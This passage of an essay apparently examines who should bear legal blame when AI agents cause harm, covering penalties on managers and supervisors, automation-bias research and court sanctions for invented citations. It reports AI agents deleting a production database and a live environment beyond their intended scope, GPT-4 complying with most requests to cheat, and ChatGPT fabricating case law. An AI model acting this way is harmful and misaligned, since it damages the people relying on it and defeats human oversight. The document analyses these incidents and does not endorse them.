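Suppose now that the freight company has ample assets, no insurance and no way to avoid being identified. If it always pays the full $10m after an accident, the basic safeguards are its cheapest option. But the decision may fall to an operations director. The $0.2m comes out of her budget this year, while shareholders would pay for an accident, perhaps after she has left.

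Suppose her bonus is 5% of whatever her department saves, so the safeguards cost her $10,000. They cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. If an accident would cost her $100,000 in lost pay while she looked for another job, the safeguards are worth only 6% × $100,000 = $6,000 to her, and she leaves them out. Leaving them out makes her $4,000 better off and the company $0.4m worse off in expectation.

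The board could order her to buy the safeguards or change her bonus, and the threat of a $10m bill gives it a reason to. In a small company the owner often runs the business, so the problem hardly arises. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, note that more than 95% of the firms convicted in American federal courts between 1984 and 1988 were closely held, meaning a few people owned them. In a company with many shareholders, managers carry much of the burden of preventing harm but do not directly bear the firm's liability for it. Coffee (2022) doubts that corporate fines put much pressure on such companies, because even record fines seldom affect the share price and companies can easily absorb them.

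### What a fine on the employee adds

Even a firm that wants its staff to be careful has limited power to punish them. It can dismiss an employee, who may find another job, or sue her, though she probably has little money. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state should punish employees as well as firms when the worst penalty a firm can impose is too mild.

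In their example, an accident causes $500,000 of harm. It has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if she takes care. For someone who supervises an AI agent, taking care might mean reading its alerts properly. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 but reduces expected harm by $15,000, so she should do it. The firm cannot see how careful she is, so the most it can do is refuse to pay her after an accident.

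She will do the job only if her pay averages at least $30,000 after the cost of any care she takes. If the firm expects her to be careful, it must offer $32,323, which she receives 99% of the time. But care reduces her chance of losing that wage by only three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to her. Care costs her $2,000, so she takes the risk instead.

If she also faces a $100,000 fine that only the state can collect, she takes care. Doing so lowers her chance of losing her wage and paying the fine by three percentage points, which is worth about $4,000 to her.

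| Per employee | Firm alone liable for $500,000 | $100,000 fine, firm liable for $500,000 | $100,000 fine, firm liable for $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected wages | $30,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Firm's expected liability | $20,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Firm's total cost | $50,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 |

The firm has to pay her $1,000 more to cover the risk of a fine, but it still saves money because she causes fewer accidents. In the middle column, it pays for $100,000 of the harm twice, once through liability and once through wages. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore subtract the fine from the firm's liability, so that the price of its product equals the true cost.

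The fine does not have to match the harm. In this example any fine above $34,000 would work, because the employee only chooses between taking care and not taking it. If she can choose any level of care, the requirement is much stricter. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that for a $1m accident, an employee whose work is worth $50,000 to her would need $939,000 in collectible assets before her firm could get her to take exactly the right amount of care.

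The state can collect more money from an employee than her firm can, because the threat of jail for not paying gives her a reason to borrow from relatives. If even that is too little, the state can threaten prison as the penalty itself. Polinsky and Shavell recommend punishing employees only for negligence while keeping the firm strictly liable. An employee who meets the standard of care then avoids the penalty entirely, which gives her a stronger incentive to meet it. If courts make no mistakes, nobody goes to prison.

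They also conclude that raising the firm's penalty above the harm would not make its employees more careful, because the firm is already doing all it can. That holds for a firm that minimises its costs, but not for the freight company if its board has never looked at the operations director's bonus. A larger fine might lead the board to do so.

### When it makes no difference who pays

An old objection to personal penalties is that it doesn't matter which party the law penalises, because wages will adjust. Polinsky and Shavell prove a version of this. Suppose a court moves $10,000 of a penalty from a firm to an employee, and the firm would have docked her pay by at least that much anyway. The firm now owes $10,000 less and docks her $10,000 less. Neither is better or worse off, and she takes the same care as before.

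The proof requires that the state can take no more from her than the firm can, and the $100,000 fine in the example works because that condition is not met.

Wages also have to reflect the risk. A supervisor can hardly ask for the right extra pay if nobody knows how often a new agent will go wrong, and a junior employee may have no bargaining power anyway. If she accepts the job without a higher wage, she bears the penalty and the firm pays too little.

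Arlen and Kraakman point out that a firm will not compensate employees for the risk of being punished for deliberate offences that it does not want and that they can avoid committing. The firm's penalty should then equal the full harm, without subtracting what the employee pays.

Finally, a company can undo a personal fine by reimbursing the employee. Polinsky and Shavell would allow this as long as the firm's and the employee's penalties add up to the harm, because the two would weigh her relief at not risking a fine against the chance that she takes less care. This argument is reasonable for a junior employee but less convincing for directors who approve one another's reimbursements with shareholders' money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids the firms it regulates from paying fines it imposes on their staff.

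### Firms that would rather not know

The freight company turned down free monitoring software because the logs would have raised its chance of having to pay for an accident from one in four to one in two. A larger penalty would give it even more reason to refuse the software.

| Penalty after an accident | Expected payment without monitoring | Expected payment with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| $10m in both cases | $0.10m | $0.15m |
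| $40m in both cases | $0.40m | $0.60m |
| $40m without monitoring, $20m with it | $0.40m | $0.30m |

Arlen and Kraakman analyse this effect for crimes by employees. They distinguish preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less profitable, from policing measures, which make detection and punishment more likely. Strict liability encourages a firm to prevent misconduct, since fewer offences mean fewer penalties, but it can discourage policing, because the firm may be penalised for each offence it uncovers.

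They favour combining strict liability with duties to monitor, investigate and report. A firm that fulfils those duties still pays the harm divided by the probability of detection ($10m ÷ 0.5 = $20m in the freight example), and a firm that neglects them pays more. The freight company would install the software if the penalty for going without it exceeded $30m, and the last row uses $40m.

The scheme depends on someone being able to tell real monitoring from monitoring that exists only in a policy document. Coffee complains that American prosecutors and courts give extraordinarily generous credit for compliance plans that failed, and that companies rarely report their own misconduct despite the rewards for doing so. Hamdani and Klement show that very severe penalties on a whole professional firm might also backfire by discouraging monitoring within it.

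Policing deters employees because they fear being caught. It cannot deter an AI agent, so logs and alerts are useful only if they lead someone, often the supervisor, to stop the agent or repair its setup. A personal penalty gives the supervisor a smaller version of the freight company's problem. Recording a near miss may help her prevent the next accident, but it also creates evidence against her.

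### The Senior Managers regime in Britain

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had often escaped blame by saying they knew nothing or that a committee had decided. The Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is meant to remove both excuses. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her if it proves she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

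This applies a negligence test to the manager in addition to any liability the firm has, so it resembles the arrangement that Polinsky and Shavell recommend. It also establishes in advance who is responsible. The freight company's director could not claim afterwards that the agent's account settings belonged to the IT department if her statement listed them as her responsibility.

The most relevant case so far involved ordinary software. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new system built by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had not done enough to check the sister company's assurances that it and its suppliers were ready. Executives who buy AI agents will often be in the same position, relying on another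 company's assurances about a system they cannot inspect themselves.

The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 applied the existing regime to AI without creating a new role. In firms that have these posts, the chief of operations generally answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. Responsibility is harder to assign when a trading desk subscribes to an agent on its own, because the head of the desk chose the task and the permissions, and the chief of operations may not know that the agent exists. It is also unclear how much checking is reasonable when a model's behaviour is hard to predict. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to issue guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers.

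A bank's operations chief could reasonably be expected to know whether anyone has tested an agent, whether it has a spending limit, and who can switch it off, but not to read every payment it makes. Personal penalties are probably most useful for preset limits like these, because people have time to think when they set them.

### Responsible corporate officers in America

American law has a harsher version for a narrower set of offences. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses and wrote to him. He asked his staff to deal with the problem, but the inspectors found rodents again on a second inspection. A jury convicted him personally, and the trial court fined him $250.

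In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the offence or took part in it. An officer can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

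Personal penalties can include prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced the egg producers Jack and Peter DeCoster to three months in prison each after eggs from their company caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

If the doctrine were applied to AI, it would cover a chief executive who learned that an agent had broken into another company's system, told a deputy to fix the problem, and never checked before it happened again. But the doctrine mainly covers food, drugs and pollution, and there is no general AI safety statute under which to apply it. Lawmakers and prosecutors are still interested in personal liability. The sponsors of the Hawley-Murphy bill want prison terms for some offenders, and a Florida lawsuit names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

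Buell, a law professor at Duke, argues that aiming incentives at managers becomes more important, and harder to get right, when they did not personally commit the offence. That will usually be the case in accidents with AI agents. The British design seems the better fit. Liability depends on what the manager did, so careful managers are not punished for unlucky accidents, and managers know in advance which agents they are responsible for. The American doctrine is easier to enforce, but it gives managers less reason to delegate carefully because they can be convicted even if they do.

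### Blame, paperwork and silence

A company that must name someone as responsible may choose someone it considers expendable. The Senior Managers regime limits this by requiring the regulator to approve appointments to the most senior posts, but no similar rule protects a supervisor who is blamed for an agent she could not really control.

Personal liability also produces paperwork, because a manager who expects an investigator to ask for proof of reasonable steps will want signatures and certificates whether or not they prevent anything. A supervisor who has to approve 400 bookings a day can approve them all without checking, and the record will look the same as if she had checked each one. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mistaken verdicts weaken the case for punishing employees. Someone who might be found negligent despite being careful may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile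 work, especially if they dislike risk. An operations director might ban a useful agent because she would bear part of the penalty for an accident but receive little of the benefit from cheaper bookings.

The most serious drawback of personal penalties is that they discourage people from reporting problems. An agent's near misses are the best warning of what it may do next, and the people who see them first are the ones a regulator might punish. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although the protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI supervisors would forgive honest mistakes that are reported promptly and keep the heavy penalties for concealment. It would deter carelessness less but produce more information, which is probably a good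 trade while so little is known about how agents fail.

### Whether answerable people supervise machines better

These penalties are based on the assumption that people watch a machine more carefully when they expect to answer for it. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s, in research on automated aids for pilots and automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid despite better information that contradicts it.

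In *Automation*, Skitka measured both errors in an experiment with 80 students, who tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an aid that told them when to act. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and the experimenter told the aided group that the aid was not always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

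Students who used the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they stopped checking for themselves, even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was.

Unlike that experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) varied accountability. Students made fewer errors of both kinds if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar effect. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among students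 who were accountable.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had imposed it, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may reduce errors even when an outside demand does not, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel responsible. The imposed accountability may have added little because licensed pilots already answer for their flying.

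These results do not carry over easily to today's agents. The students expected only to explain themselves to a researcher, which is much milder than a fine or prison, and their aid only gave advice about a few gauges. Research on current AI is thin and does not clearly show that accountability helps. In one experiment with an AI system that supported decisions, people checked the data more after hearing about errors the system could make, but not after hearing only that they were responsible. So a company that wants better supervision should probably show supervisors how the agent fails before threatening them with penalties. Penalising executives could encourage that training, even if penalising supervisors achieved little.

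### People who cheat through a machine

Supervisors can also misuse an agent on purpose, and delegating to it may help them avoid feeling or looking guilty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. A participant who rolled a two and reported a six earned four extra cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine.

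Among participants who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. The figure dropped to about 75% when participants wrote explicit rules for the machine, and to about 50% when they trained it by choosing an example dataset. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest. The results were nearly the same in a second study that let people choose whether to delegate.

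The dial exaggerates the contrast a little, because only its extreme accuracy setting counted as honest. Someone who moved it one notch from there out of vague ambition counted as a partial cheat. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent.

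Instructions in ordinary language did not have the same effect. About a quarter of them asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat fully, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they were paid to comply. In a similar game about tax evasion, the figures were 61% and 26%. Prompts that forbade the specific form of cheating reduced the machines' compliance much more than general appeals to ethics did.

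An employee who refuses a dishonest order protects the public and sometimes her boss. Replacing her with an agent removes that protection, which strengthens the case for penalising whoever gives the order. The results also bear on how to define the offence. If a manager is liable only for what she explicitly told an agent to do, she has a reason to set a vague target and not ask how the agent meets it. A duty to take reasonable steps would cover that case too. Nobody in these experiments faced a penalty, so the results don't show whether such a duty would restore honesty.

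### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers' use of AI in court filings is close to a field test of personal penalties. A lawyer who files a brief is personally responsible for it, can check a citation in minutes, and can lose their licence. If personal penalties can make anyone supervise AI output properly, they should work on lawyers.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, stood by them when challenged, and handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Willison (2025) recalls expecting the story to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake.

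The record since then looks discouraging. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. By 17 May 2026 there were 1,455. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American.

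Most of the American entries concern people without a lawyer, who have no licence at stake. Vaquill counts 587 that involve lawyers:

| Year | American entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October | 361 |

Penalties are usually small. Only 158 of these entries record a sum of money, and the median is $3,000, counting orders to pay the other side's fees. Vaquill found 116 entries with a professional sanction. A few penalties are much heavier. The largest sum is $110,204.38. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

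Becker's formula shows why a $3,000 penalty might not be enough. Suppose a lawyer saves two hours, worth $600, by not checking a brief. The penalty deters her only if she thinks her chance of receiving it is above 20%. If the penalty is instead a suspension that costs her $100,000, a chance above 0.6% is enough. Embarrassment and lost clients may matter more than either penalty, but the database does not record them.

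Some lawyers keep relying on unchecked AI work even when the risk is obvious. In a New York trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer filed another brief containing a false citation after a judge had warned him about them. He had put his work through three rounds of AI review without checking the cases himself. His client lost the case by default in February 2026, and in October the court ordered $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

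The rising count still does not show that sanctions fail, because lawyers use AI more than they did, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. If AI-assisted filings had increased fivefold between 2024 and 2025, and courts had become three times as likely to catch a false citation, the count would have risen from 14 to 210 even if lawyers were just as careful as before. The actual count was 207, but nobody knows how much use or detection grew. Sanctions could have made each lawyer more careful while the total kept rising.

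The database is also limited because it includes warnings as well as punishments and omits false citations that nobody noticed. Lawyers may also have trusted the wrong tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research which found that specialised legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering.

A better test would compare how often AI-assisted briefs contain false citations in courts that punish heavily and in courts that do not. This comparison is possible because similar errors lead to very different consequences. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) lists responses ranging from a warning to suspension. Researchers would have to check a random sample of briefs, including those that no judge had questioned.

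The court orders give lawyers a clear reason to admit their mistakes. When a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), it wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer noticed his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day and served 90 days of it.

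## Blame on people who lacked control: the moral crumple zone

A lawyer can check a citation in minutes, so it is fair to hold him responsible for an invented one. People who supervise machines often have much less control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, a person can become a moral crumple zone by taking the blame for an automated system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

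### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of a reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get in because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The control room staff also had no direct reading of the reactor's water level and inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

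On 11 April, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident "primarily" to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe the workers were trying to fix, and had kept the reactor running.

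Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. To recover, the pilots had to point the nose down. But the flight computer treated readings at extreme angles as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

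Elish argues that automation had left the pilots badly prepared. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. American certification rules also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under those rules only the pilot can be blamed when the handover goes wrong.

These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Elish chose two famous accidents that fit her concept, and she quotes particular headlines instead of counting the coverage. She says her subject is how people, mainly Americans, perceive blame, not who is legally liable. As a counterexample, she discusses the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. People blamed the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because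 the harm emerged slowly. By the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

### A test of control

"Limited control" is too vague for a court or a company investigating an accident. It is more useful to check whether the person had the information, time, authority and skill to change the outcome. Someone who lacked any one of these may not have had control. For example, a supervisor who sees an agent going wrong but needs her manager's permission to stop it does not control it.

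The staff at Three Mile Island had hours to act, but they had the wrong information. The Air France pilots had full authority and a few minutes to act, but the warnings were misleading and the pilots had little practice flying by hand.

The answer can also depend on which decision one examines, since someone who could do nothing in the last few seconds may have had weeks to prepare. And it matters why a condition was missing. A supervisor is not at fault for lacking information her screen never showed, but she is if she missed an alert because she was watching television.

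### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

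The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When the software identified an emergency, Uber's design held back the brakes for a second so that the safety driver could take over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the crash. Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact.

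The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez had a clear view, full authority over the car and three weeks of training, and she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She therefore passes the test of control, though only narrowly, because she had so little time to react. Uber had far more control, as its later changes show.

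| Precaution | On the night of the crash | When testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee in the car | None, after a change about five months earlier | Two employees again |
| Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | On |
| Checks that the driver is watching the road | Video that supervisors rarely reviewed | Live monitoring, with alerts to the driver and a supervisor |
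| Emergency braking by Uber's own software | After a delay, and only if it could prevent a crash | Without the delay, even if it only reduces the impact |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber switched off Volvo's factory braking system because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other. But in Volvo's simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

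Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges because a county prosecutor had cleared it, as Awad, Levine and colleagues note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family.

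The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The human factors website Visual Expert calls this ranking surprising, because the NTSB accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes him calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

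Vasquez was at fault, so hers is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But she alone faced a criminal penalty, although Uber could have prevented the death in several ways. Arizona did suspend Uber's permission to test, and the company stopped testing on all public roads for nine months. It also made the changes in the table without being convicted, so blaming Vasquez did not remove all the pressure on it. But some of that pressure came from a federal investigation, and most accidents with AI agents will not get one.

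### PocketOS and Kiro

Jer Crane had only nine seconds to stop the agent that was deleting PocketOS's database, and he did not know what its access token could do. According to the website Bubbles, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also let it delete storage volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports Crane saying that nobody at PocketOS had realised this.

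Crane had more control before the deletion. He could have stored a recent copy of the data elsewhere, which would have saved PocketOS most of its trouble, since Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data. He could also have kept login keys out of the agent's reach. His critics are right about both points, but only Railway could limit what its tokens could do or require confirmation before a deletion. If Crane took all the blame, Railway would have less reason to fix either problem for its other customers.

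Amazon's account of its own outage is harder to assess. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025. Reuters reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

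"User error" could refer to the engineer who ran Kiro or to whoever set the engineer's permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as The Decoder reports. If the engineer did not expect them either, he or she lacked vital information. But Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts (PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*). An engineer who read a request to delete the environment and approved it would have had control. It is unclear from the public accounts whether that happened.

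Amazon also argues, correctly, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. But the agent was still a cause of this outage, which required both its choice to delete the environment and permissions that allowed it. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells such agents to its customers, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer to blame permissions. Amazon responded to the outage by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. Only the company could introduce that rule, so it had at least some control over the outage.

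### How people divide the blame

Awad and colleagues ran five experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines. In one, six months before Herzberg's death, 786 Americans read about imaginary cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in, participants rated humans about 17 points higher than machines on a 100-point scale that combined blame with responsibility for causing the death.

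The difference arose because people judged the machine less harshly when it shared the car with a human. The table gives the average rating of the machine (or its manufacturer) in this experiment and a second one.

| | No human driver | Human as backup | Human as main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 68.0 | 57.2 | 53.4 |
| Second experiment | 75.6 | 59.5 | 48.5 |

The machine made the same kind of mistake in each case. A company could therefore reduce the blame on its product by putting a human in the car, even if the human made no difference to safety.

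The size of the effect varied a lot. When 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, they rated the human about 11 points higher than the machine. When Awad and colleagues repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was only 2.6 points, which is probably the best guide to public opinion. Participants also judged brief hypothetical cases alone, whereas jurors hear evidence for days and then deliberate. Awad and colleagues nonetheless expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to correct this.

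A Miami jury's verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) suggests that juries can be harsh on manufacturers too. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6m, and the jury added $200m in punitive damages.

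The jurors blamed the human more than the company, but Tesla ended up owing four times the $60m the plaintiffs had offered to settle for, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending that summer. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

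Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there was no basis for punishing Tesla because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This treats blame as a fixed quantity, so that more blame for the driver means less for Tesla. Compensation works that way when a court divides one loss between two parties. But punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave badly without being the main cause of a crash. The foundation's other argument, that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible, is more relevant.

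### How misplaced blame weakens deterrence

If a court put three-quarters of the freight company's $10m penalty on a supervisor who could not have lowered the risk, the company would pay $2.5m after each accident. Its expected cost would be the same as if it paid the full $10m one time in four, so it would again buy no safeguards. The penalty would give the supervisor a strong reason to prevent accidents, but no way to do so.

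The company would also have a reason to employ her just to absorb blame. Without safeguards it has a 10% chance of an accident, so moving $7.5m of the penalty to someone else would save it an average of $0.75m a year, far more than most supervisors earn. Elish mentions the term "liability sponge" for people in this position.

The *Benavides* figures can be read in the same way. If $42.6m is 33% of the loss, the jury valued the loss at about $129m. With punitive damages, Tesla's bill is 1.9 times the loss. The three states' proposed limit would reduce the bill to about 1.3 times the loss, and removing punitive damages would reduce it to a third of the loss. McGee's share serves a purpose, since he could have kept his eyes on the road, but it gives Tesla no reason to improve the car.

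Employees differ from customers like McGee, at least when it comes to compensation. Blaming the freight company's supervisor would not stop the port from collecting from the company, because of vicarious liability. In England, blaming her might even help the port, because it could not claim vicarious liability for the agent's act alone. Blaming her would mainly help the company escape criminal charges, regulators' fines and bad publicity.

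Misplaced blame can also end an inquiry too soon. If the company dismisses a supervisor for missing an alert, the replacement will face the same badly designed screen. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, an expert on air accidents, who objected in 1974 that a finding of "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted investigators to use more specific categories, such as errors induced by the aircraft's design.

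### The "rogue" agent

The opposite mistake is to blame the agent, so that no human has to answer for what it did. When PocketOS lost its data, the headline of LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* described the deletion as if the agent had rebelled. An employee's defiance can partly excuse an employer, but the excuse is poor when the supposed rebel is software that the company chose, connected to its systems and gave permissions to. If people accept that excuse, the victim bears the whole loss.

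This excuse is older than AI agents. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" as one of four barriers to accountability. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that psychological language also leads companies to choose the wrong fixes. Microsoft said in 2023 that long conversations could leave its Bing chatbot "confused". The company then limited the length of conversations and offered users a choice of tones, which Lasser-Chere and colleagues compare to managing a troubled person. They think a more technical description would have drawn attention to other measures, such as a separate filter on the chatbot's output.

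They admit they cannot show that different words would have led to different decisions, and that limiting conversation length made technical sense anyway. Their argument is more persuasive as a warning about investigations. Explaining an incident by saying "the agent went rogue" leaves out who gave the agent its access and who could have stopped it.

Whom a company wants to blame often depends on what it sells. A company whose customers suffered an outage may want to blame the agent or its maker, while a company that sells agents, like Amazon, may want to blame the user. In both cases, it is worth checking who had the information, time, authority and skill to prevent the failure.

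### Supervisors who neglected the control they had

Critics could reply that this excuses supervisors too easily. McGee took his eyes off the road at 62 mph, and Vasquez streamed a show throughout a trip on which her main job was to keep watch. Earlier in the trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. If the law never punished such people, others would have less reason to pay attention.

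This is a good argument for penalising choices but a weaker one for penalising lapses. Vasquez decided to stream a show before any emergency arose, and the threat of losing her job or going to prison could have influenced that decision. It is much less clear that a threat can keep someone alert through hours in which nothing happens. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. A company that relies on one person's constant vigilance should expect that vigilance to fail.

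Even where a supervisor is plainly at fault, the company often controls how likely she is to be caught. Uber prohibited phone use, and its policy was to dismiss drivers who broke the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers using their phones, although it rarely checked the video, and it dismissed only nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. In Becker's terms, the penalty was high but had a low probability of being imposed. Regular video checks, which only Uber could carry out, would have raised that probability.

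### Matching blame to control

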